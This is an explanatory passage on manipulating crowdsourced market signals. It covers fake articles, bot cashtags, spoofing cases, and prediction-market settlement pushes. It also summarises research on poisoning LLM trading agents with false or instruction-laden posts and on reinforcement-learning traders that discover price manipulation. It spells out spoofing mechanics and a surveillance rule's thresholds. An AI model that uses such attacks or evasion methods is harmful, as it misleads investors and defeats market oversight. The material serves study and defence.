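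*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* found that paid fake articles on Seeking Alpha drew much more attention than legitimate ones, that commenters showed no sign of being able to detect them, and that the site's editors were only slightly better. This is a problem for the Reddit method, which depends on commenters to correct misleading posts.

Software was more precise but missed most of the fakes. Kogan and colleagues used a program that counts the kinds of words liars tend to use or avoid (liars say "I" less often, for example). With a strict threshold, it flagged 18 articles, 17 of them fake, but missed the other 154 fake articles.

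The scheme also hurt honest writers, because after the SEC's investigation became public, people traded less in response to all articles on these sites, including legitimate ones. In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, the published version of the study, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) put the drop in trading volume at 23.5 percent for small companies. The 2019 draft also found a decline on Motley Fool, a rival site that the SEC was not investigating, but none for articles in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. For a model that predicts trading from such articles, this is drift, because articles that looked the same as before now led to less trading.

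Fake financial articles are most common when there is little reliable information to check them against. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a study of 125,475 crowdsourced financial articles in which fake ones clustered in the days before a company's quarterly earnings report, when uncertainty was highest. The fake articles lost their influence once the report came out.

### Bots that promote obscure shares

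On Twitter, people mark a post about a share with a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by the share's code, such as $AAPL for Apple. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, collected about nine million tweets from May to September 2017 that named at least one of 6,689 US shares. They counted hourly mentions of each share and found 1,926 spikes, hours in which the count was more than ten standard deviations above that share's average.

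Retweets made up 60 percent of the tweets in a typical spike, compared with 23 percent of all the tweets. Tweets in the spikes also named more companies, usually a few famous ones and many obscure ones. The obscure ones mostly traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges, where the rules for companies are much looser. Cresci and colleagues found that the companies named together mostly came from different industries and differed in size more than companies picked at random would. The most likely explanation is that somebody was advertising the obscure shares to people who were looking up the famous ones.

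The researchers then examined the 25,957 accounts behind the 100 largest spikes. Their detector writes out each account's actions as a string of characters, rather like DNA, and looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar strings. It classified 71 percent of the accounts as bots. Twitter suspended 37 percent of the accounts over the following months, and the detector had flagged 94 percent of those. If the detector's classifications and Twitter's suspensions were unrelated, that figure would have been about 71 percent, so the suspensions are decent confirmation of the detector's results. These results cover only the accounts behind the largest spikes, not everyone who tweets about shares.

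The bots may have fooled people, programs or both, though Cresci and colleagues did not measure whether prices moved. An investor who searched for tweets about Apple might have noticed an unfamiliar company and bought its shares. A program that counted mentions would have recorded a sudden surge of interest in that company even if no investor had read the tweets. Earlier researchers had suggested buying or selling a share automatically whenever tweets about it spiked, and a program that followed this rule would have traded in response to the bots. Cresci and colleagues also mention Cynk Technology, an unknown company that was briefly worth $6 billion in 2014. A news report they cite blamed its rise on trading programs that had picked up a fake online discussion of its shares.

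### Posts written to fool a model

Xie and colleagues tested an attack that readers were not supposed to notice. They targeted three models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall, with data on 88 shares from 2014 to 2016. An outsider can't edit other people's tweets, so the attack added one new tweet that quoted an existing one with a single word replaced by a near-synonym. In one example, the original tweet said that the mining company BHP expected details "to be filled in on Tuesday". Replacing "filled" with "exercised" in the copy changed the model's prediction from up to down. Quoting a relevant tweet also helped the copy get past the filter that selects tweets for the model.

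One added tweet flipped between 12 and 20 percent of the predictions that the models had got right. Replacing a word at random flipped between 4.5 and 12 percent, so the models were rather unstable even when the change was not designed to fool them. In a simulation, an investor who followed one model's predictions for about two years turned $10,000 into $7,500, and the attack reduced this to $4,300. The extra loss is large, but few people would have kept using a model that lost a quarter of their money even without the attack. The attack also used the model's internal calculations to choose its words, and an outsider would rarely have access to these.

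Later attackers needed less access. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated trading system in which several copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, divide the work. One reads social media posts, one reads news and one reads companies' financial accounts, and a coordinator turns their reports into a trade. They replayed trading in Apple shares in November 2021 and supplied between 15 and 75 percent of the social media posts the system read.

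False posts that were randomly cheerful or gloomy did little harm. When they were all gloomy, the system's return for the month fell by 0.6 percentage points with 15 percent false posts, by 3.2 points with 30 percent, and by 4.4 points with 75 percent. The social media reader's forecast shifted by 0.78 with 15 percent false posts and by only 1.41 with 75 percent. About half of each shift reached the coordinator's forecast, because the other two readers had seen no false posts. A single model that read everything lost 5.2 points with only 15 percent false posts. The best protection was three coordinators with overlapping jobs and a fourth that gave less weight to whichever disagreed with the others, which kept the loss to at most 1.1 points. Splitting the job between one copy that looked for reasons to buy and another that looked for reasons to sell did almost as well, with a loss of at most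 1.3 points.

The trading losses come from one share in one month, and they depend on how its price moved. Gloomy posts make the system lose money when a share is rising, but they could improve its results in a falling market, as Sua and colleagues acknowledge. The shift in the forecasts is better evidence. Sua and colleagues also assumed that the false posts would reach the system. Supplying 30 percent of the posts about Apple would take an enormous number of accounts, but a few dozen might be enough for the kind of company that Cresci's bots were promoting.

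Researchers disagree on whether dividing the work protects such systems. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested attacks that included ordinary posts with added instructions aimed at the model. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, it concluded that no arrangement is inherently robust. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) calls robustness a "largely unaddressed concern" for older software that scores the tone of financial text.

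False claims about mood seem to influence trading agents less than false facts do. When Wang and Saxena gave a trading agent several kinds of false text, claims that the mood around a share had turned changed its decision 51 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for fabricated news of specific events, such as a chief executive's arrest. Even 51 percent is a large effect, because the agent never changed its decision in 150 control runs without false text.

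### Accounts run by AI

The bots Cresci studied were fairly easy to catch because they behaved alike. Many had similar names, profile pictures and joining dates, and retweeted the same things at the same time. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models remove these clues. Each account can keep its own personality for months, write in its own voice and join conversations at different moments, while all of them work toward the same goal. Investigators would have to look for coordination across many accounts over time, and platforms restrict access to the data that would show it.

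Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network with up to 100,000 AI agents to study such campaigns. Some agents are ordinary users and others are operators with a hidden goal. The researchers run the simulation with and without the operators and compare how far the users' opinions move. A false post counts only if a simulated user comes across it, so the simulation measures how well a campaign fools readers. An operator who wanted to corrupt a nowcast wouldn't need to reach readers, because a program that collects posts by keyword picks them up whether or not anyone has seen them.

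None of the researchers discussed here describes a real AI-run network caught trying to move a nowcast. The attacks on trading models were all experiments, and Olejnik's network is a simulation. This is weak evidence that no such networks exist, because none of these studies looked for one on a live platform, and one would be hard to find. Forty comments on r/europe over two months, each from a different account and in a different style, would give moderators little reason to suspect anything.

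## Spoofing: fake orders in financial markets

Exchanges publish orders to buy shares within a fraction of a second, and trading programs add them up to estimate where the price is about to go. An order should be a more reliable signal than a Reddit comment, because the buyer has to pay if somebody accepts it. But a trader can cancel an order before anyone accepts it, and until then a fake order looks exactly like a real one.

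### The order book

A limit order is an offer to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one. If nobody takes the offer, it waits in the order book, the exchange's public list of open orders. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the best bid, the lowest price anyone will sell at is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Orders at the same price wait in line, oldest first.

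Many traders write to this list and nobody checks whether they mean what they write, so it is a crowdsourced signal. Short-term price models often condense it into the imbalance between the two sides,

$$I = \frac{B - A}{B + A}$$

where $B$ is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy and $A$ the number they are offering to sell. The imbalance is 1 if there are only buyers, −1 if there are only sellers, and 0 if the sides are equal.

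*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how well imbalance at the three best prices on each side predicted the price change over the next second, using data on five Nasdaq shares from June 21, 2012. For Microsoft, a rise in imbalance from 0 to 1 went with a price rise of 0.48 half-spreads (a half-spread is half the gap between best bid and best ask). For Intel it was 0.35, and for Apple, Amazon and Google, which had much wider spreads, it was at most about 0.03. In cents, the price rises were more alike, at 0.13 to 0.24. One day in 2012 is a small sample, but a fraction of a cent per share is valuable to a program that trades thousands of times a day.

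### One spoof, step by step

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply and demand. Suppose a trader wants 200 shares of a company whose order book looks like this:

| Price | Side | Shares before | Shares with the fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.03 | Sell | 300 | 3,300 |
| $50.02 | Sell | 300 | 300 |
| $50.01 | Sell | 400 | 400 |
| $50.00 | Buy | 400 | 400 |
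| $49.99 | Buy | 300 | 300 |
| $49.98 | Buy | 300 | 300 |

Before the spoof there are 1,000 shares on each side, so the imbalance is 0, and anyone who wants shares immediately has to pay $50.01. The trader then offers to sell 3,000 shares at $50.03. The imbalance becomes (1,000 − 4,000) / 5,000 = −0.6. A model using Microsoft's slope would predict that the price will fall by 0.29 half-spreads, or about 0.14 cents, within a second. Over ten seconds the slope grows to about two half-spreads, so the predicted fall is about 0.6 cents.

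Some programs withdraw their offers to buy, and others hurry to sell at $50.00 before the price drops. The trader buys 200 shares from them at $50.00 and immediately cancels the offer to sell 3,000. The book is balanced again and the price drifts back up. The trader can then use a fake buy order to sell the 200 shares at $50.01, for a profit of two dollars. The risk that the fake sell order is filled is small, because buyers would first have to take the 1,000 shares ahead of it.

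Checking the prediction against the actual price seconds later doesn't expose the fake order, because the programs that predicted a fall sold their shares and made the price fall. The coin in the earlier example came to match its published forecast in much the same way.

A fake order may move the price less than this arithmetic suggests, because the slope was estimated from orders that were presumably mostly honest. Nandi and colleagues tested this in ABIDES, a simulated market where 1,116 programs trade with each other and only their reactions move the price. They added a program that displayed orders just behind the best price and cancelled them without trading. The price moved in the direction of the display by about 0.09 half-spreads in one second and about half a half-spread in five. A display six times as large had no greater effect, and one placed five ticks (price steps) away had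 almost none in the first second. Even the nearby orders may have worked partly by absorbing real trades rather than by misleading other traders.

### Navinder Sarao and the crash of May 6, 2010

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing, which it defines as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades (quoted in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). The best-known offender is Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from his home in Hounslow, west London, and traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

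According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao spoofed this market from 2009 to 2014, both by hand and with custom software. One program placed a block of about five sell orders at successive prices, at least two ticks above the best ask. When the market moved, it moved the whole block within half a second, so that the orders stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Sarao used the program about 3,653 times and made at least $9.7 million, or roughly $2,600 per use.

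A second program kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind one of his orders, the program added one contract to it, and the exchange's rules then sent the order to the end. Sarao made about $1.3 million this way. He also placed 802 orders by hand, each for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed. He usually cancelled them within two seconds and made about $1.9 million from them.

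On March 10, 2014, Sarao placed five sell orders of 300 contracts each, together worth about $140 million, and cancelled them all almost an hour and a half later.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016 and agreed to give up $12.9 million. The sentencing guidelines called for 78 to 97 months in prison (Fortune, 2016). In January 2020 the judge imposed no jail time (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). Sarao had helped prosecutors understand other spoofers, and the judge remarked that he lived with his parents in a bedroom with stuffed animals.

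People still disagree about how much Sarao had to do with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share indexes plunged and rebounded within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, concluded that his orders caused significant imbalances in the order book. According to the National Law Review, his conduct contributed to the crash, but Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, cite later analysis that casts doubt on this.

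The plea agreement supports at most a modest role for Sarao in the crash. He used the block program about 14 times that day, and its orders made up just over 20 percent of the sell side on average while it was running. In an otherwise balanced book, that share would produce an imbalance of about −0.11, a much weaker signal than in the example above. Sarao had also used the program on May 4 and 5 without a crash. He admitted to heavy spoofing on May 6 but not to causing the crash. This evidence doesn't rule out that his orders mattered more than usual because the market was already falling.

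### What it costs to ignore the book

Traders could protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book. Wang and colleagues built a simulated market to find out what traders would lose by doing so. In it, either 28 or 65 traders arrive at random times and buy or sell one unit each of a single stock. The stock's true value varies randomly but tends to return to a long-run average. Each trader has an imprecise estimate of the true value and private reasons for wanting more or fewer shares.

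Some of the traders, known in the literature as "zero intelligence" traders, estimate the value from what they have seen themselves and add a random profit margin. Others also learn from the book. A learning trader who wants to buy estimates the chance that an offer at price $P$ will succeed as

$$f(P) = \frac{T + A}{T + A + R}$$

Here $T$ is the number of recent buy orders at $P$ or lower that led to a trade, $A$ is the number of sell orders at $P$ or lower, and $R$ is the number of buy orders at $P$ or higher that nobody accepted. The buyer then chooses the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of success times the difference between the share's value and the price.

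Suppose a buyer thinks the share is worth 110. At a price of 100, $T + A$ is 6 and $R$ is 4, so the chance of trading is 0.6 and the expected gain is 10 × 0.6 = 6. At 102 the chance is 0.7 and the expected gain is 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, so the buyer offers 100. Now a spoofer adds 14 buy orders at 100 that never trade. The chance at 100 drops to 6/24 = 0.25 and the expected gain to 2.5. The fake orders are below 102, so the expected gain there is still 5.6, and the buyer now offers 102.

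The spoofer in the simulation kept a fake buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, while the real orders on each side averaged only 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. Prices rose in every setting the researchers tried, and more so in the smaller market. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in simulations that spoofing is much less profitable in markets with plenty of real orders.

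With their strategies held fixed, the learning traders' combined gains fell by an average of 184 units in the smaller market, about 1 percent of the most that all traders could have gained. The traders who ignored the order book could not be misled by other people's orders. They gained 19 units because some of them sold to buyers who were paying too much.

The spoofer's own profits rose only slightly, from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. Most of the profit came from buying below the long-run average and selling above it, which worked without any fake orders. But the spoofer traded only one unit, and a larger real trade might have gained more. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the spoofer could always cancel its fake orders in time, which favors the spoofer.

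The researchers then let the traders switch strategies until nobody could gain by switching. The table shows the share of possible gains from trade that the traders achieved in three of the markets. A range means the market settled in more than one way.

| Market | Traders may learn from the book, no spoofer | Traders may learn from the book, spoofer | Nobody may learn from the book, no spoofer |
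|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, steady value, good private information | 99.0–99.2% | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| 65 traders, steady value, poor private information | 98.7% | 98.9–99.0% | 99.2–99.5% |
| 65 traders, volatile value, fair private information | 96.8–97.4% | 92.1% | 93.0% |

In the first market, ignoring the order book would have cost traders about ten times as much as the spoofing did, so most of them kept reading it (78 percent, down from at least 88), and the spoofer always had somebody to mislead. In the second market, ignoring the book cost nothing, which is surprising given how little the traders knew on their own. In the third, between 32 and 37 percent of the traders learned from the book until the spoofer arrived, and then all of them stopped. Spoofing did the most damage there because it made a genuine source of information not worth using.

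In the simulation, learning traders who ignored the price level where the fake orders stood did about as well with a spoofer as without one. This was only a partial remedy, because the spoofer could put the orders at another level, though they moved the price less there. Wang and colleagues also tried having the exchange hide the best one or two price levels from everyone. This often made spoofing unprofitable in calmer markets, but in the volatile market traders lost more from the missing information than they had lost from the spoofer.

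### Models trained on the order book

A formula like $f(P)$ has only a few inputs, and a person can see how a fake order changes each of them. This is much harder with a neural network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of model on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model received one minute of data, condensed to an average of the prices in the book weighted by the number of shares at each. It predicted whether that average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Even profitable models typically beat guessing by only a few points.

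The researchers then had a program search for small extra orders that would make the models predict wrongly. For one neural network trained on Ford, about $24,000 worth of orders, or 0.4 percent of the shares in the book, cut accuracy from 36.6 to 7.2 percent. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut it by only 3.4 points. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, against $9 for Ford, and fewer of them changed hands, so an attacker could not adjust the orders as finely.

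This first attack was unrealistic because the program had access to the model's internal workings and to the whole minute of data in advance. Goldblum and colleagues then used one model to compute a single schedule of orders beforehand, and tested it on models the program had no access to. One such schedule flipped 40 percent of a different network's correct predictions on Ford to the direction the attacker wanted, with orders amounting to 0.8 percent of the book. That network had seemed the hardest to fool in the first attack, but that result was misleading.

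The search also produced something like spoofing without being given any examples of it. Its orders tended to sit at the outer edges of the order book, where they are unlikely to trade. However, the models were deliberately simple, and the simulated market did not react to the extra orders as real traders would. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) misled three trading models by altering the stream of market data before it reached them. This attack requires access to the stream, whereas anyone with a trading account can add an order to the book.

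### Programs that learn to manipulate

A trading program may also learn to manipulate a market without being told to, if manipulation is profitable. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward, which for a trading program is usually profit. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) describe a model in which a learning algorithm comes to manipulate the order book through a sequence of actions, none of which is manipulative on its own. They conclude that conditions on Nasdaq favor this kind of learning.

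Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, found something similar without any fake orders. In their simulated market, a trade twice as large moves the price by less than twice as much. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that push it down less. The learning program discovered profitable schemes of this kind without being given the rules of the market. When prices were moderately volatile, it did better than a conventional method that knew the form of the rules and had to estimate only the numbers. When they were very volatile, neither method found a profitable scheme. Every order here is real, so a ban on orders that the trader intends to cancel would not cover it. (Traders also move prices with real trades to win bets on those prices.)

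Language models have behaved better so far, at least in one simulation. Nandi and colleagues had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade in 1,680 short sessions. Their task was either to buy a fixed quantity cheaply or to keep offering both to buy and to sell. The surveillance rules raised alerts only because the models sometimes traded with themselves, never for spoofing. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design fake orders that would get past surveillance, it refused all 240 times. One model's refusals are limited reassurance, because an ordinary search program then found schedules that got past the rules.

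### Inferring intent from cancellations

An honest order and a spoof order can be identical in every detail that the exchange records. The difference is whether the trader meant to cancel, so surveillance software has to infer this from patterns. One of the rules in the simulation by Nandi and colleagues raises an alert when the same account does all of the following:

- places an order at least three times as large as the quantity normally available at the best prices, and close to those prices
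- trades on the opposite side while that order is open
- cancels the order within three minutes, with less than a tenth of it filled

Cancelling orders is, on its own, weak evidence of spoofing. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95 percent of Nasdaq limit orders, half of them in less than a second. Much of this comes from market makers, who earn the spread by offering to buy and sell at the same time. They must replace their orders whenever the price moves, or others will trade with them at outdated prices. Market makers also regularly trade on one side and cancel on the other, as spoofers do.

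Nandi and colleagues compared their rules with two alternatives. One divides the number of orders an account places and cancels by the number of its trades. The other is a small statistical model trained on examples of honest and manipulative sessions.

| Method | Random spoofing schedules caught | Schedules designed to avoid the rules caught | Large market maker wrongly flagged | Other honest traders wrongly flagged |
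|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 64 of 100 | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders per trade | 99 of 100 | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Trained model | 100 of 100 | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The trained model's perfect detection score overstates its ability, because its training examples came from the same family of schedules as the test. It might miss a spoofer who traded in another style. All of the model's false alarms were in sessions of the large market maker, whose business depends on cancelling orders frequently. If 10 out of 1,000 such sessions involved spoofing, the model would flag all 10 along with about 150 honest ones.

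*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) presents a neural network that estimates how far each new order is likely to move the price, and from that how much a spoofer could gain by placing it. The paper finds that 31 percent of large orders on cryptocurrency exchanges could have spoofed the market. These orders were not necessarily spoofs, since a sincere order to sell a large holding moves the price in the same way.

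Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the order book, and Sarao's software provided some. A trader who wants to sell benefits from being near the front of the queue, so a program whose only function is to lose that place makes sense only for orders that are not meant to trade. Sarao had also told regulators in writing that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, when he had placed nearly 20,000.

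Surveillance also depends on someone following up on the alerts. Between 2008 and 2016, JPMorgan traders, including the heads of both trading desks, placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in futures on precious metals and US government bonds. The bank did not stop the spoofing, even though its own surveillance system raised alerts, the CME and the CFTC made inquiries, and one of its traders alleged misconduct. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million, made up of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in restitution and $172.0 million in surrendered profits. This was the largest sum the CFTC had ever imposed (CFTC, 2020).

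## Prediction markets: pushing the odds and the settlement price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar when a candidate wins costs 62 cents, people read the price as a 62 percent chance of winning. The price is a nowcast that anyone with money can move. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the big platforms, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026 (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*).

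A manipulator in a prediction market has to buy real contracts, unlike a spoofer, who cancels orders before they trade. Some buy contracts to push the odds, so that voters or officials misjudge how likely the event is. They usually expect to lose money on the contracts and gain something elsewhere. Others hold a contract and corrupt its settlement source (the reading, price or report that decides which side gets paid) to collect the payout.

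### Why a manipulator might make the odds more accurate

Politicians have often bet on themselves to look like winners. In 2003, worries that terrorists would place misleading bets helped end plans for the Policy Analysis Market, a market in geopolitical events (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). But Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make the price more accurate.

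Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and a manipulator buys contracts until the price is 70 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 70 cents and earn an average of 10 cents per contract. If finding the true chance takes $500 of research, selling 5,000 contracts covers the cost. If the price were 61 cents, covering it would take 50,000 contracts, and probably nobody would do the research.

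Hanson and Oprea put this argument into a model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle developed. In Kyle's simplest version, one trader knows what the contract is worth, and "noise" traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only everyone's combined orders and sets the price. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the contract's value, as far as the market maker knows, and $N$ the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order. The informed trader's expected profit is then

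$$\frac{S \cdot N}{2}$$

If $N$ doubles, the informed trader can hide an order twice as large among the noise and make twice the profit. The price is as accurate as before, because the larger informed orders exactly offset the extra noise. But if traders can buy better information, the higher profit leads them to buy more of it, and the price becomes more accurate.

The manipulator in Hanson and Oprea's version has a target price and loses more the further the price ends up from it. If other traders know that manipulators tend to push upward, they subtract the expected push, so the average target has no effect on the price. They can't subtract their uncertainty about the target, which works like a larger $N$.

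The paper lists its model's simplifying assumptions, which a commenter quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. They include unlimited budgets, no trading costs, and a single manipulator whose strength of desire to move the price is common knowledge. If the honest traders run out of money before the manipulator does, they can't push the price back, however much they know.

Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders had a reason to mislead outside observers who forecast an asset's value from its market price. The traders tried to do so, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) point out that manipulators in such experiments bore their own trading losses, which might not deter a rich terrorist.

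Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulators. A contract was worth either 100 or 0, and each of eight traders got a hint that was right two times out of three. Each hint doubles the odds in its direction, so if six hints point to 100 and two to 0, the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of 100, and a market that pooled all the hints would have a price of 94. Forecasters watched the trading and bet on the value. The manipulators knew the true value, had plenty of money, and earned a reward only when the forecasters bet wrongly. They destroyed the market's ability to pool the hints and misled the forecasters, although unaccepted offers remained informative. The experiment had only one session of each version, but the result fits the theory's weak spot, its assumption about budgets.

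### Random pushes in 817 markets

Past attempts to manipulate real markets are hard to judge because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem by pushing prices at random on Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market and people trade in a play currency called Mana. At the time, users could turn 100 Mana into a one-dollar donation to charity.

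Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 yes-or-no markets on subjects from the US election to the Oscars. In each one, they either made a single bet that raised or lowered the price by 5 percentage points, or did nothing. They then compared the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the two groups (points) | Share of the push undone |
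|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The uncertainty range for the last gap is about 3 to 8 points, so some effect clearly remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a racetrack experiment in which the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes, but the experimenter had cancelled those bets before the race.

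These pushes were very cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 Mana, or two dollars. Manifold's software takes the other side of every trade, and it sets the price from its stock of $y$ Yes contracts and $n$ No contracts:

$$\text{price of Yes} = \frac{n}{n + y}$$

In markets that open at 50 percent, the software keeps the product $y \cdot n$ constant, where $y$ and $n$ are the numbers of Yes and No contracts it holds. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each. A trader who pays 105.5 Mana gets 201 Yes contracts, which leaves the software with 904.5 Yes and 1,105.5 No contracts and raises the price to 55 percent. If the true chance is 50 percent, the 201 contracts are worth 100.5 Mana on average, so the trader has an expected loss of 5 Mana, or five cents.

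Rasooly and Rozzi also built a model to explain why other traders undo only part of a push. In the model, traders dislike risk and have limited money, so each bets only a little against a price that seems wrong. In a simulation with 11 traders of differing opinions, the price moved only about 40 percent of the way back. Traders may also learn from the price. If a trader who believes the chance is 50 percent gives the market price a weight of 0.4, a price of 55 raises that belief to 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 50 = 52 percent. When a push changes traders' beliefs, part of its effect on the price is permanent.

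The model implies that markets should resist better when they have more traders and when those traders have less need to learn from the price, and they did. Markets reversed 47 percent of the push within a week when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gave traders a second opinion, compared with 23 percent otherwise. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33 percent, against 17 percent in the rest. Markets where someone had traded in the previous 24 hours reversed 51 percent, against 19 percent in the quiet ones. Only the last difference is statistically significant at the usual level. Busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways, so trading activity may not be what protected them.

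Play money probably doesn't explain the lasting effects. Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 of them by 4 points each, spending about 16 dollars per bet. Prices there seemed to recover somewhat faster, but the effect was still visible on all six days for which they had complete data. The experiment still provides little evidence about a presidential election market with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size might last longer there, because it would cost more to undo and look more like an informed bet.

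### How both results can be true

Hanson and Oprea compare a market that might contain manipulators with one that can't, while Rasooly and Rozzi compare a market that somebody pushed with one that nobody did. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* explains the difference. If a particular manipulator buys and everyone else behaves the same, the price goes up. But if traders know in advance that manipulators may be present, they do more research and bet more, which makes the price more accurate on average, though it can still be wrong on the day that somebody pushes it.

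In the Manifold experiment nobody had a reason to expect a manipulator, so nobody did extra research. The reward was also too small to justify an hour of research. In the example above, a trader who moves the price back from 55 to 50 percent pays 95.5 Mana for 201 No contracts worth 100.5 on average, and so earns five cents, the same amount that the push cost.

The reward for undoing a push grows in proportion to the stakes. If the software held a million contracts of each kind, at a dollar apiece, the push would take $105,500 and undoing it would earn about $5,000. That is enough to pay for some research, but the trader would need $95,500 in cash to collect it. Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore most plausible for markets with high stakes, many well-funded traders and widespread suspicion of manipulation, and least plausible for the thousands of small markets on obscure questions,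 which are often the only public source of odds on them.

### Moving the price that settles a bet

Traders can't correct the odds through research when a manipulator changes the result that a contract settles on. Some contracts settle on physical readings that someone could tamper with, but the fastest-growing ones settle on the price of an asset, which traders can move by buying or selling it.

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. The contract settled on a price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Traders who exploit price differences between exchanges keep the prices close together, so a large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, also moves the combined price.

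Suppose Bitcoin is $10 below its starting price ten seconds before the market closes. A trader holds 5,000 "Up" contracts bought at 10 cents each, $500 in total. The trader buys 30 bitcoins on Binance, which lifts the price by $15, and the contracts pay $5,000. If the trader then sells the bitcoins at a loss of $10 each, the push has cost $300 before fees.

This could work even in a market as large as Bitcoin because the manipulator only has to outweigh the last few seconds of trading. In the median window, traders exchanged about 105,000 Polymarket contracts and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. In half of all windows, the price ended less than 0.066 percent away from where it started.

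### What happened when the contract launched

Dai and colleagues used the launch as a natural experiment. They compared trading on Binance from February 12 to April 8, 2026, with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any contracts of this kind. They split each five-minute window into 30 ten-second intervals and measured the net order flow in each, which is the amount traders bought minus the amount they sold, counting only trades in which they accepted someone else's offer.

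Before the launch, the last ten seconds of a window looked like most of the rest of it. After the launch, net order flow in those seconds was about 50 percent higher relative to the rest of the window, and the price moved about 15 percent more. The surge was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract cost between 40 and 60 cents just before the end. These windows, about 6 percent of the total, are the ones in which a small push is most likely to change the winner.

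The price also tended to bounce back. About a tenth of the movement in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten, and about a quarter did in the windows that were close to even. There was no such reversal in the months before the launch. If traders had been buying because of good news, the price should have stayed up.

To see whether the pushes worked, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in each window's last ten seconds by the median for the ten-second intervals that made up most of the window. They flagged the top tenth, 1,613 windows with a ratio of at least 16, which they call manipulated. More of these windows than of the others fell at night (56 percent against 40) and on weekends (44 against 27), when fewer people trade and the same push moves the price further. The table shows how often the underdog won.

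| Price of the favorite ten seconds before the end | Underdog won, other windows | Underdog won, flagged windows with a push toward it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100 cents | 1% | 34% |

A side that looked almost certain to win lost 34 percent of the time when a late burst of trading pushed against it, compared with 1 percent normally. The table shows that these bursts decide bets, but not that anybody intended them to, because a large sale for an unrelated reason would also lower the price and change the winner. The last row also covers everything from 90 cents to almost a dollar. Manipulators would presumably choose the contracts nearer 90, which are easier to overturn, so part of the difference may come from which windows they picked.

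### Was it hedging?

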